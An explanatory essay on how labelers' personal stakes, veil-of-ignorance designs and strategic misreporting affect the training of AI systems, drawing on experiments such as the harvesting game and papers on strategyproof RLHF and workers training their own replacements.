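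One reason may be that the studies used different baselines. Treiman and colleagues' control group heard nothing about training, while all of the Frankfurt dictators knew that they were training an algorithm that would affect at least one other person's earnings. People could change their behavior when they learn that they are training an AI, but not change it further when they learn that the AI will affect two more people.

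Fairness may also have come more naturally in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because a responder who rejects an unfair offer defends both herself and future players, while a dictator who gives up money helps the receiver at her own expense.

In both programmes, having a personal stake in a role they were sure of did not make people train an AI more fairly. Treiman and colleagues' players behaved about the same whether they or strangers would face the AI, and so did the Frankfurt dictators who trained an algorithm alone. Giving dictators an extra share of the future dictator's money did not make them more generous. The experiments were small and could have missed a modest effect, but their results agree.

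Responsibility seems to matter more than a personal stake. Dictators became more selfish when other people helped to train the algorithm, even though its decision still affected them. Shared responsibility could also explain why the dictators who learned about a future pair did nothing to help it. The future dictator's choices counted as much as their own in training that pair's algorithm, so they were only half responsible for the result.

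A stake made people fairer only when they didn't know which role they would have. If they knew they would be the dictator, the stake gave them no reason to think about the receiver. The stake was still necessary, because a person who gets nothing from the outcome has no reason to care which role she is given.

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant how much of a tenant's deposit he can keep because of a worn carpet. Answer A explains that landlords usually have to accept ordinary wear. Answer B suggests ways to describe the wear as damage. A labeler who rents her home and expects to use the assistant has a tenant's stake in the choice. She may choose A because it is more honest, or because it would help her. If she thought she might one day rent out an apartment, she would have more reason to ask what would be fair to both sides. She might still choose A, but she would be less likely to support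 an answer that cheated the landlord.

Every user wants an accurate answer to the blood-thinner question, so a patient doesn't have to imagine herself in a different role. Uncertainty about roles is therefore most likely to help with questions where users' interests conflict with each other or with those of people who never use the assistant.

### From dividing money to comparing answers

The dictators had far more influence on their AI than any labeler has on a commercial model. In the baseline group, each student alone controlled an algorithm that decided about half of her earnings, which averaged around €13 in total. A labeler whose extra care over 500 comparisons is worth 20 cents to her has much less at stake. Klockmann and colleagues point out that if information about other people doesn't affect someone who is the only source of training data, it is very unlikely to affect someone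 who is one of many sources.

The dictators who shared the training with 99 others most closely resemble labelers who must use the model. They had to accept the algorithm's decision but could barely influence it, and they were the most selfish group. The experiment had no comparison group that pooled its data in the same way to train an algorithm that affected only strangers, which is roughly the position of an ordinary labeler. Without one, we can't conclude that exposure made these people more selfish, or tell whether it helps when influence is small. Adding such a group would be an inexpensive and useful next step.

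Selfishness is also different in labeling, because a dictator could earn more money with each choice, while a careless labeler only saves time. If sharing the work makes labelers feel less responsible, they may read less carefully. That is a reasonable guess, but the dictators had only four numbers to read, so their choices can't confirm it.

None of the tasks required any knowledge or had a correct answer that people could find by working harder. The experiments show how a stake changes what people ask an AI to do. Developers also want labelers to check answers carefully, and the experiments didn't test whether a stake would make someone look up a drug interaction or notice a mistake in the middle of a long answer.

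Dividing $10 is an unusually simple case, even among questions of value. Most people agree that a $9/$1 split is unfair. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with allocating donated kidneys, where people disagree about whether to prioritize those who have waited longest, the young or the most urgent cases. On such questions, labelers who all try hard to teach a model fairness might teach it incompatible things.

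Fairer training data is also not obviously better. The players in the ultimatum game behaved differently because they knew an AI was learning from them. That change introduces error if a developer wants to predict how people will respond to real offers. But it may improve the data for a developer who wants to know how people think an AI should behave, since the players may have been showing the AI their principles instead of their habits.

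No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments. The newer ultimatum-game studies come from the original researchers, and the two Frankfurt studies share a baseline group of 34 students, who could have distorted both results if they were unusual. Klockmann and colleagues chose group sizes large enough to detect differences of about seven percentage points, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

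Klockmann and colleagues recommend making people's individual responsibility for an algorithm explicit. A developer could do this without giving anyone a stake, for example by telling a labeler which of the model's later answers her ratings helped shape. The developer would first need a way to trace that influence, and the labeler would have to read the information.

They could also give one person sole charge of a small area, such as questions about rental deposits. She could no longer assume that someone else would correct her mistakes, but a careless or biased judgment that a hundred colleagues might have outvoted would go straight into the model.

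## Choosing rules for an AI without knowing how they will affect you

The Frankfurt dictators became much less selfish when they didn't know whose money they would share. This suggests a compromise between feedback from people with a stake and people without one. The people who write an AI's rules would have to live with them, but they wouldn't know beforehand whether the rules would help or hurt them.

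The best-known argument for choosing rules this way comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people agreeing on the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, their talents, or even their own values. Each wants to do well, but nobody can tailor the rules to her own situation. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls thinks they would reach the same conclusion.

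The veil hides only particular facts about people and their society. Someone choosing a rule about medical advice could still know that ibuprofen is risky with blood thinners, but she wouldn't know whether she took blood thinners herself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, considers what principles for AI people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance. He expects them to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and thinks they might want advanced AI to give special weight to the worst off.

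### The worst position or the average one

Rawls thought that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that they should maximize their expected well-being. If they assume an equal chance of being anyone, that means choosing the rules with the highest average well-being.

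Suppose four people harvest trees with an AI's help, and some have better land than others. The table shows invented harvests under two rules the AI could follow.

| Position | AI helps the worst-off | AI maximizes the total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst land | 6 | 2 |
| Second worst | 8 | 4 |
| Second best | 10 | 16 |
| Best land | 12 | 18 |
| Average | 9 | 10 |

Maximin favors helping the worst-off, because the smallest harvest is then 6 instead of 2. Maximizing the total gives the largest expected harvest, but Harsanyi's theory is about well-being, and an extra tree may matter less to someone who already has many. If well-being is the square root of the harvest, its average is 2.98 when the AI helps the worst-off and 2.91 when it maximizes the total. Harsanyi's theory then also favors helping the worst-off, so if people make that choice in an experiment, it doesn't prove that they follow maximin.

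Harsanyi objects mainly that maximin ignores probabilities. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however unlikely a crash is. Even if death were 100,000 times as bad as the better job is good, maximizing expected well-being would favor the flight if the chance of a crash were below about 1 in 100,000.

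Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he defended using it when the choice is permanent, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and the other options could have intolerable results. Most rules for a chatbot have less serious consequences, and the developer can revise them. Rules for an AI that decides who gets housing or medical treatment come closer to meeting Rawls's conditions.

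### The harvesting game

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested which rules people choose for an AI. They recruited 2,508 people for five online experiments and analyzed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four, and the researchers randomly gave each member a field with many trees or few. The participant alone chose the rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. One option was to "collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" at the start. The other was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the fields with the most trees. The researchers promised participants a bonus for every tree from their own field, including those the AI harvested.

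Some participants knew their field when they chose the rule, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards. In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 0.003 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 0.002 |
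| 3. Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 0.036 |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | 0.049 |
| 5. Rules labeled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect | 0.21 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the rule that helps the worst-off behind the veil with the odds among people who knew their field. If half of the people who knew their field chose that rule, for example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of people behind the veil did. The first experiment's estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise. The second and third experiments were much larger, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so an odds ratio a little above 2 is a better guess.

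Participants played for real money, at most £1.50 for the harvest. The researchers paid everyone the full amount whatever they chose, to be fair to people who had given up money for others, but participants didn't know this in advance. The other group members were always computer programs, although participants thought they were human in every experiment except the fourth.

Someone behind the veil might help the worst-off out of fairness, or in case she turned out to be one of them. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness mattered more. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." But people gave these explanations after choosing, and anyone defending a decision to help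 the disadvantaged would naturally call it fair.

The veil also changed participants' choices in the fourth experiment, but fairness is a harder explanation to apply there because they knew there was nobody else to be fair to. Some may have been protecting themselves against being assigned a bad field, or following a habit of helping whoever has least.

In the fifth experiment, people saw charts of what each rule would do but no written description. Those behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than those who knew their field, but they weren't significantly more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that without a written description, people may be less likely to do the kind of moral reasoning that changes their choice. The wording can't explain the earlier results by itself, since people who knew their field had read the same descriptions.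 But perhaps the veil changes choices only when a phrase like "most disadvantaged" makes it obvious which rule is fairer. Or 196 people may have been too few to detect an effect as modest as those in the two large experiments. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary for DeepMind, overstates the result by saying that the pattern appeared in all five versions.

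A developer that asks people to choose between rules should test several wordings of each rule. If people's choices change with the wording, whoever writes it has a lot of influence over which rule is chosen.

Participants also had complete control over their AI. The experiments are therefore more relevant to constitution drafters than to labelers, although even drafters would usually have to agree with each other.

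### Keeping to the agreement

Rawls had a second argument, which doesn't depend on maximin. The people behind the veil know they will have to keep to whatever they agree, even if they end up in the worst position. They therefore "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept" (Rawls, quoted in Waldron, 2015, *The strains of commitment*). Rawls called the difficulty of keeping to an agreement that has turned out badly for you the "strains of commitment".

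Rawls used this idea against rules that maximize total or average well-being. Such rules can demand great sacrifices from some people so that others, who may already be better off, can gain more. He doubted that those who lost out could willingly keep supporting the rules. Waldron considers this argument independent of the case for maximin, which he calls precarious.

The strains of commitment are a reason to give the people who choose an AI's rules a real stake in them. A drafter who may be subject to a harsh rule has to consider whether she could live with it before she agrees, whereas someone who will never use the assistant can approve the rule without asking that.

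After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to imagine playing again in a new, randomly chosen field and to say which rule they would want. The informative cases are participants whose original rule had helped them but no longer would. The table shows how many of them kept that rule in the second experiment.

| Original rule | Chosen behind the veil | Chosen knowing their field |
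|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% kept it | 30% kept it |
| Maximize the total | 29% kept it | 33% kept it |

The two groups probably contained different kinds of people, so the difference between 66% and 30% may not show that the veil makes people more committed to their choice. Many of those who knew they had a poor field must have chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they had no reason to stick with the rule when it no longer did. People behind the veil couldn't choose it for that reason, so more of them probably believed in it. A developer might still value the veil, because a rule is likely to last longer if its supporters believe in it.

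The veil also didn't make people more likely to keep whatever rule they had chosen. Of those who chose from behind the veil to maximize the total, 71% abandoned that rule when they imagined moving to a poor field, as Rawls would have predicted. A third of those who chose from behind the veil to help the worst-off also abandoned their rule, even though no money depended on the second choice. More might do so if keeping the rule cost them money.

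### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that people can easily approve of a rule without wanting to live under it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) asked Americans about crashes in which a car must kill either its passenger or people on the road. In the first of six surveys, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

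The veil clearly favors sacrificing a car's passenger to save ten pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car sacrifices its passenger, and a 10 in 11 chance if it doesn't. Maximin alone doesn't settle the case, because the worst outcome is death either way. Harsanyi describes a version, which he says Rawls favored, that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. That version also favors saving the pedestrians.

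But a person who buys a car knows that she will be the passenger. In the third survey, people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a family member in the car, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. Yet their median likelihood of buying the car, on a scale up to 100, was 19 if it would sacrifice them both and 50 if it would protect them. In the sixth survey, the median was 21 if the government required cars to minimize deaths and 59 if it didn't.

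Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could increase deaths overall. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, some people who refuse to buy them because of a very rare dilemma will die in ordinary crashes.

Developers could face the same problem. People might agree that an assistant should refuse to help a landlord invent damage to a carpet, but a landlord with a worn carpet can switch to another assistant. A rule that people chose behind a veil of ignorance does little if those it burdens can leave, so it would work better where users can't easily switch, such as in a housing court that uses one AI for everyone.

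These surveys asked about imaginary purchases, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected that attitudes might change as the cars became familiar. Taking the passenger's perspective also doesn't always make people selfish. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier study by Frank and colleagues, in which most people favored sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. People who took that perspective were only somewhat more protective of the passenger than those who took the pedestrian's.

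### When helping the worst-off is a mistake

People behind the veil chose the more generous rule in the harvesting game, but that doesn't make it the right one. Harsanyi describes two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Always helping the worst-off would mean treating the patient with cancer, but Harsanyi thinks common sense favors treating the one who would recover fully.

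An assistant could face a milder version of this choice. Suppose very short, simple answers slightly help the users who find reading hardest, but leave out details that nurses need. A strict rule of helping the worst-off would require the short answers, however many nurses went without the information. An assistant can often adapt its answers to the user, but where it can't, someone has to decide how much loss to other users a small benefit to one group justifies.

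The harvesting game offered only two rules, so it couldn't show whether people would have preferred a compromise. In earlier experiments on dividing wealth, the political scientist Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the rest. Weidinger and colleagues cite this finding and recommend testing such mixed rules for AI too.

The veil can remove a motive for getting facts wrong, but it can't supply the facts. If the patient on blood thinners didn't know she took them, she would have no reason to hope that ibuprofen was safe, but she would also lose the experience that makes her feedback valuable. Rawls's veil allows general knowledge, so a developer could give everyone the drug warning. But the developer would first have to hear about problems that only patients have noticed.

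### Approximating a veil

Participants in the harvesting game lacked only one fact, the quality of their field, and only for a few minutes. Real drafters know who they are, and a doctor drafting a constitution can't forget that she is a doctor. Rawls says that anyone can take up the view from behind the veil simply by reasoning as if she didn't know her own circumstances, but research on self-serving bias suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

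The easiest way to approximate a veil of ignorance is to ask people to imagine an equal chance of being each person a rule affects. When psychologists tried this with dilemmas about scarce medical equipment, it shifted people's later judgments toward saving more years of life. That is closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's. Gabriel and McKee write that people have also used the veil to help groups agree on issues from criminal sentencing to taxation.

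Another easy measure comes from Rawls's requirement that rules be general. A developer could reject any proposed rule that names a particular group or company, or describes one so narrowly that no other fits. This would stop only the most obvious favoritism. For example, a rule that the assistant must always recommend seeing a doctor is general but still benefits doctors.

A developer can create real uncertainty by assigning roles at random after people have chosen a rule. The harvesting game did this with fields, and the role-swap treatment in Frankfurt did it with money. Neither involved a language model, and there seems to be no published test in which labelers rated a chatbot's answers before being randomly assigned the role they would use it in.

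Such a test could use the carpet dispute. Labelers would choose between an assistant that explains the law honestly and one that helps landlords exaggerate damage. They would then draw lots to be landlord or tenant and use the chosen assistant to settle a dispute over a real $100. Suppose exaggeration wastes $20 on a longer argument and the payments are as follows.

| Assistant | Landlord gets | Tenant gets | Average |
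|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $20 | $80 | $50 |
| Helps exaggerate | $50 | $30 | $40 |

A labeler who knows she will be the landlord earns $30 more with the assistant that exaggerates. If she is equally likely to have either role, she earns $10 more on average with the honest one. Not knowing her role removes her financial reason to favor one side, but she still has a reason to prefer the assistant that leaves the two sides with more money in total.

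The developer would have to choose the odds carefully. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users take blood thinners. If drafters have a 50% chance of being in such a patient's position, they will give these patients' interests far more weight than if they have a 2% chance. An equal chance of being anyone, as in Harsanyi's approach, would mean 2% odds. A developer that wants to give vulnerable users special protection might set the odds higher, but it would then be making part of the moral decision itself.

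Another option is to assign drafters to cases at random. They could, for example, write a rule for all rental disputes, knowing that they will later have to accept the assistant's decision in one chosen at random. They couldn't tailor the rule to that case because they wouldn't know which one it was. This also seems untested for AI training. It works only if people write the rule before they see the case, since a labeler who rates individual answers can tell which side resembles her own.

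Drawing lots can make someone a landlord for an afternoon but not old, disabled or seriously ill, so a healthy drafter would have to rely on her imagination for the rules that matter most to those groups. A developer could help by having people from those groups describe their experience with the assistant before anyone chooses a rule.

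## Whether people with a stake report their preferences honestly

Drawing lots for roles would remove a labeler's reason to favor one side, but most labelers already know which side they are on. A tenant who expects to use an assistant might claim to want much more protection for tenants than she does, because she expects landlords to push for less. This is strategic misreporting, which, unlike self-serving bias, is deliberate.

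### Three labelers and one setting

Suppose three labelers decide how cautious an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 5 and 8, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. If the third labeler reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5.67, which is closer to what she wants. The first labeler can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average back to 5.

Both labelers have lied and neither has gained, but each would do worse by being the only one to return to honest reporting. The lies also mislead the developer about how much people disagree. They cancel out only because the example is symmetrical. If the labelers wanted 2, 5 and 6, honest reports would average 4.33. The third labeler has more room to exaggerate than the first, so exaggerated reports of 0, 5 and 10 would raise the average to 5.

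If the developer uses the median, or middle report, the third labeler gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median is still 5. If she reports 4, the median falls to 4, further from the 8 she wants. The first labeler can't gain by reporting 0 either, so everyone may as well report honestly.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far other users' preferences are from it. Suppose 51 users want a caution level of 3 and 49 want a level of 9. The median is 3 and the average is 5.94. If each user's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between her preferred level and the chosen one, the median does slightly better, with a total of 294 against about 300 for the average. But if large distances are disproportionately worse, so that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the totals are 1,764 for the median and about 900 for the average. The median is a poor choice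 when a large minority badly needs something that the majority could easily do without.

With 10,000 labelers, one person who reports 10 instead of 8 raises the average by only 0.0002. But if a third of them do it, the average rises by 0.67, as it did with three labelers. Exaggeration is therefore mainly a danger when many people with the same interest do it.

Labelers usually choose between answers instead of reporting numbers, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers gentle answers and would honestly choose them in 73 of 100 similar pairs. A reward model trained on her choices would score gentle answers about 1 point higher. If she exaggerates her mild preference by choosing them 95 times, the gap grows to about 3 points, as it would if her preference were strong.

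### How one labeler can ruin the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) work out how much damage dishonest feedback could do to RLHF. In their model, each labeler compares a fixed set of answers. How much she likes an answer depends on its features, such as length or warmth, and the weight she gives each. She can answer honestly or as if she had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives labelers the greatest average benefit, and the labelers are representative of the people the model will serve.

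A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two recent methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. The example below, adapted from one of theirs, has two labelers. The first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, and the developer picks the style with the higher total.

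| Style | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer picks style A and the first labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the developer picks style B and she gets 0.75, while the second labeler gets nothing. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the benefit to the worst-off labeler, because she can make herself look badly off under style A.

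One dishonest labeler can eliminate almost all of the benefit. Suppose 100 labelers each gain 1 point from an accurate assistant and nothing from a useless one, while another labeler gains nothing from the accurate assistant and 0.01 points from the useless one. The useless assistant also writes in bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the last labeler falsely claims that bullet points are worth slightly more than 100 points to her, a developer who adds up the reports will choose the useless assistant, and the total benefit will fall from 100 points to 0.01.

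This works only if the method lets one person report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer could prevent the most extreme manipulation by limiting each labeler's influence. But the manipulation in the first example didn't depend on such an extreme report, so a limit would not make the method strategyproof.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a method no one can manipulate may produce a much worse model. With k labelers,

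guaranteed share of the best possible benefit ≤ 1/k

A strategyproof method for ten labelers can therefore guarantee at most a tenth of the benefit that the best model would give them.

The proof relies on a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. They showed that if at least three candidates could win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, then one voter must be a dictator, meaning that her favorite always wins.

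Kleine Buening and colleagues recast every election as an RLHF problem. Candidates become possible answers, and voters become labelers. Each labeler values her first choice at 1, her second at almost 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method that avoided dictatorship and could choose any of three or more answers would also give a voting rule with those properties, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved impossible. So a strategyproof method must either always follow one labeler's preferences or only ever choose between the same two answers.

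If the developer obeys only one of ten labelers, and the other nine find her favorite answer worthless, the total benefit is 1, even though an answer that all ten liked could have given almost 10. If the developer considers only two answers, both may be worthless to everyone.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Ten labelers from ten professions might each value an assistant that specializes in her own profession at 1, a generalist at almost 1, and the other nine specialists at 0. The generalist would give them a total of almost 10, but the favorite of a randomly chosen labeler would give them a total of only 1. If the developer instead promised to build the generalist whenever everyone liked it, a nurse could claim to have no use for it in the hope of getting the nursing specialist.

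The bound rules out any method that is both impossible to manipulate and reliably good whatever people want. It describes worst cases, and people's preferences often overlap much more, so it doesn't imply that a strategyproof method will usually lose 90% of the benefit with ten labelers, or 99.9% with 1,000.

### Using the median in RLHF

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a slightly weaker guarantee. Their method estimates each labeler's weights separately, so the developer has to keep track of who gave which answers. It then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the plausible weights.

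The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. A labeler who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because she already gets what she wants if the median is positive. Claiming to like warmth even more won't change a negative median, just as reporting 10 didn't change the median caution level.

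In practice, the features of an answer are often linked. An answer that covers every exception is usually longer, so a labeler who wants complete answers might have a reason to misreport her preference about length.

Even when the assumption holds, mistakes in estimating the weights can leave a small reason to lie. Leaving out constants and small terms, the limits are

gain from lying ≤ κ × √(d/n)

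lost benefit ≤ √(d/k) + c × k × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. κ and c are smaller when those comparisons cover more of what the trained model might do. If each labeler made four times as many comparisons, the limit on what anyone can gain by lying would halve.

Hiring more labelers reduces the first part of the lost benefit but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each has to make four times as many comparisons to stop the second part from growing, which means eight times as many in total. Developers who collect a few answers from each of many people would get little protection from this method.

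The first part of the limit also seems to require that people's preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. If 51% slightly prefer short answers and 49% badly need long ones, the median preference is for short answers no matter how many people the developer hires, even though long answers would do more good.

### Voting on one question at a time

A simpler approach is to record which answer each labeler prefers, but not how strongly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a developer can settle each question by a separate vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. The vote can be a simple majority, or the developer can pick a labeler at random for each question and follow her choice.

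They explain strategyproof methods in terms of menus. Everyone else's answers determine a menu of possible models, and a labeler who reports honestly gets her favorite from the menu. In the caution example, the other two labelers want 2 and 5, so the median gives the third labeler a menu of everything from 2 to 5. She wants 8, so her favorite on the menu is 5, and she gets it by reporting honestly. The average gives her a menu from 2.33 to 5.67. Her favorite is now 5.67, but reporting 8 gets her only 5, so she has to report 10 instead.

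Ordinary RLHF is close to a strategyproof method in one special case. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if every labeler always clicks on the answer she prefers, however slightly, she cannot exaggerate the strength of her preference. On average, the trained model then treats people as if it picked a random labeler for each question and answered as she would. In practice, people answer close questions inconsistently, which makes exaggeration possible.

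The result also assumes that the training questions resemble the ones users will ask, and that the model gives each answer about as often as labelers chose it. Developers generally train a model to favor whatever scores highest. An answer that 55% of labelers chose could then make up nearly 100% of the model's answers, so a few false votes would matter much more.

Voting has the same weakness as the median. In the worst case, a majority with a weak preference outvotes a minority with a very strong one, and almost all of the possible benefit is lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices about donated kidneys, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers to check how often this happens. Following a random labeler lost only a limited part of the possible benefit in all four cases. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what mattered and disagreed about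 how much.

The chatbot data, from 2,387 people, was less reassuring. A strategyproof method, ordinary RLHF, and a method that maximized the total benefit each left some people worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit lowered the average benefit, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. The guarantee is also hard to combine with strategyproofness, because a labeler might pretend to need it.

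### Paying for truthful reports

Another way to keep labelers honest is to charge them for the effect of their reports on other people. The usual scheme is VCG, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Suppose three clinics share an assistant. The first values long answers $60 more than short ones, while the second and third value short answers more, by $50 and $30. Short answers win because the clinics that prefer them value them $80 more in total, compared with $60 for long answers.

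If the first clinic claimed that long answers were worth $90 to it, long answers would win. But the clinic would have to pay $80, the amount the other two would lose, for a result worth $60 to it. It does better by telling the truth and paying nothing. The second clinic does have to pay, because long answers would have won without its report. Its report costs the first clinic $60 and gains the third clinic $30, so the second clinic pays the $30 difference for a result worth $50 to it.

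*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) derives payments of this kind for a platform that trains one model for several parties. Reporting truthfully remains approximately the best strategy even if the platform measures preferences with some error.

Charging people for their influence on the model is much better suited to clinics buying an assistant than to labelers earning $15 an hour. Few labelers would accept a job in which they might owe money for having an influential opinion, and many would struggle to put a price on how an assistant talks about abortion. Richer labelers could also afford to report larger amounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

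*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum as other ways to pay for honest answers. The standard versions of both assume that a labeler cares only about the money. If she also cares about the model, the payment has to be worth more to her than what she could gain by lying.

Most labelers wouldn't need a large bonus to answer honestly. In the earlier example, taking care was worth 20 cents to a labeler. If lying would gain her about as much, even a dollar for honest answers should outweigh it. The hard part is still recognizing an honest answer when people disagree.

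### What a labeler would need to know

A labeler in Kleine Buening and colleagues' bullet-point example would have to know which models the developer was considering, what other people wanted, and which feature the training method would count even though nobody cared about it. Katya didn't know whose model she was training, and Treiman and colleagues' players relied on intuition even when they would face the AI themselves.

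Simple exaggeration needs much less knowledge. A labeler who wants a more cautious assistant only has to recognize the more cautious of two answers and always choose it. Exaggeration is the more realistic threat, and methods based on the median or on separate votes are designed to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Some proposals for improving feedback would also make lying easier. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that labelers' preferences depend on what they believe the AI can do, and that a single video of its behavior changed their answers significantly. The paper suggests showing labelers the latest version of the model throughout training, which could also show them how their answers affect it. Seeing those effects might make people feel more responsible, as Klockmann and colleagues would hope, but it would also show dishonest labelers which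 lies work.

Most labelers also have too little influence to achieve much by lying on their own. Small groups are the exception. If only four people rate a model's answers in Icelandic, or only a dozen cardiologists write its test cases, each person has considerable influence and may know what the others think. Methods that protect against misreporting therefore matter more in small groups than in a pool of 10,000 labelers.

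Researchers have studied the theory of strategic labelers much more than their behavior. As recently as 2023, *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* noted that work on RLHF assumed labelers to be genuine. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to spread their own views, but they don't measure whether this happens. No published study seems to show how often paid labelers lie to change a model. Since lying would gain them so little, it may be rare, but it would also be hard to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion.

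### Training your own replacement

A labeler with an adverse stake would be better off if the model failed, which gives her a different reason to mislead the developer than wanting the model to suit her. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day for work that helps make their own jobs obsolete. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to test and improve an AI built to do their kind of work. The advisers would check how it builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals.

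These professionals could do more harm than someone who clicks on answers. For her first Mercor project, Katya wrote model answers and detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such lists because there is no objective test of good advertising copy or a good financial analysis. If an adviser left out the most important thing she knew about nervous clients, the others on the project might not notice.

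Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, use a model of wage bargaining to show when withholding makes sense. In simplified form, a worker's future wage is

wage = s × (output − AI)

where s is her share of what she adds, output is what she produces in an hour, and AI is what the employer could produce without her. Suppose her output is worth $100 an hour and her share is a half, so she earns $50. If her employer uses records of her work to train an AI that produces $60 worth, her wage falls to $20. If she is the only person the AI can learn from, she has a strong reason to hide what she knows.

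But if her colleagues have already taught the AI to produce $58 worth, her own contribution reduces her wage only from $21 to $20. An adverse stake is therefore diluted in the same way as a helpful one. Financial advisers as a group might benefit if nobody trained the AI, but an adviser who refuses loses $150 an hour while someone else does the work. An adviser who accepts and then does the work badly risks losing the job and barely slows the AI down. Cullen and colleagues think workers would have to bargain as a group to avoid undercutting each other.

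They also ran an experiment with 1,039 full-time workers in the United States. Everyone watched a video about AI at work, and one version explained that employers can train AI on records of what their workers do. People who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer. They were also more inclined to work slowly or avoid monitoring, but that difference was not statistically significant.

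Those answers were about imagined situations. When the researchers asked participants to let their survey answers be used to train an AI that fills in surveys, a real threat to part of the participants' income, the video reduced willingness by only about 3%. A later version of the experiment found a much larger effect. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that among 971 participants, 41% of those who learned about AI training turned down $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. It isn't clear why the results differ so much.

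This is good evidence that some people will give up money to avoid training a replacement. But they refused openly, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone gave worse answers. People who feel strongly about being replaced may not become labelers, which would leave the developer with fewer experts but no sabotage. In November 2026, Mercor invited the science writer John Horgan to write prompts and grade answers, and he called the choice a moral dilemma in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026).

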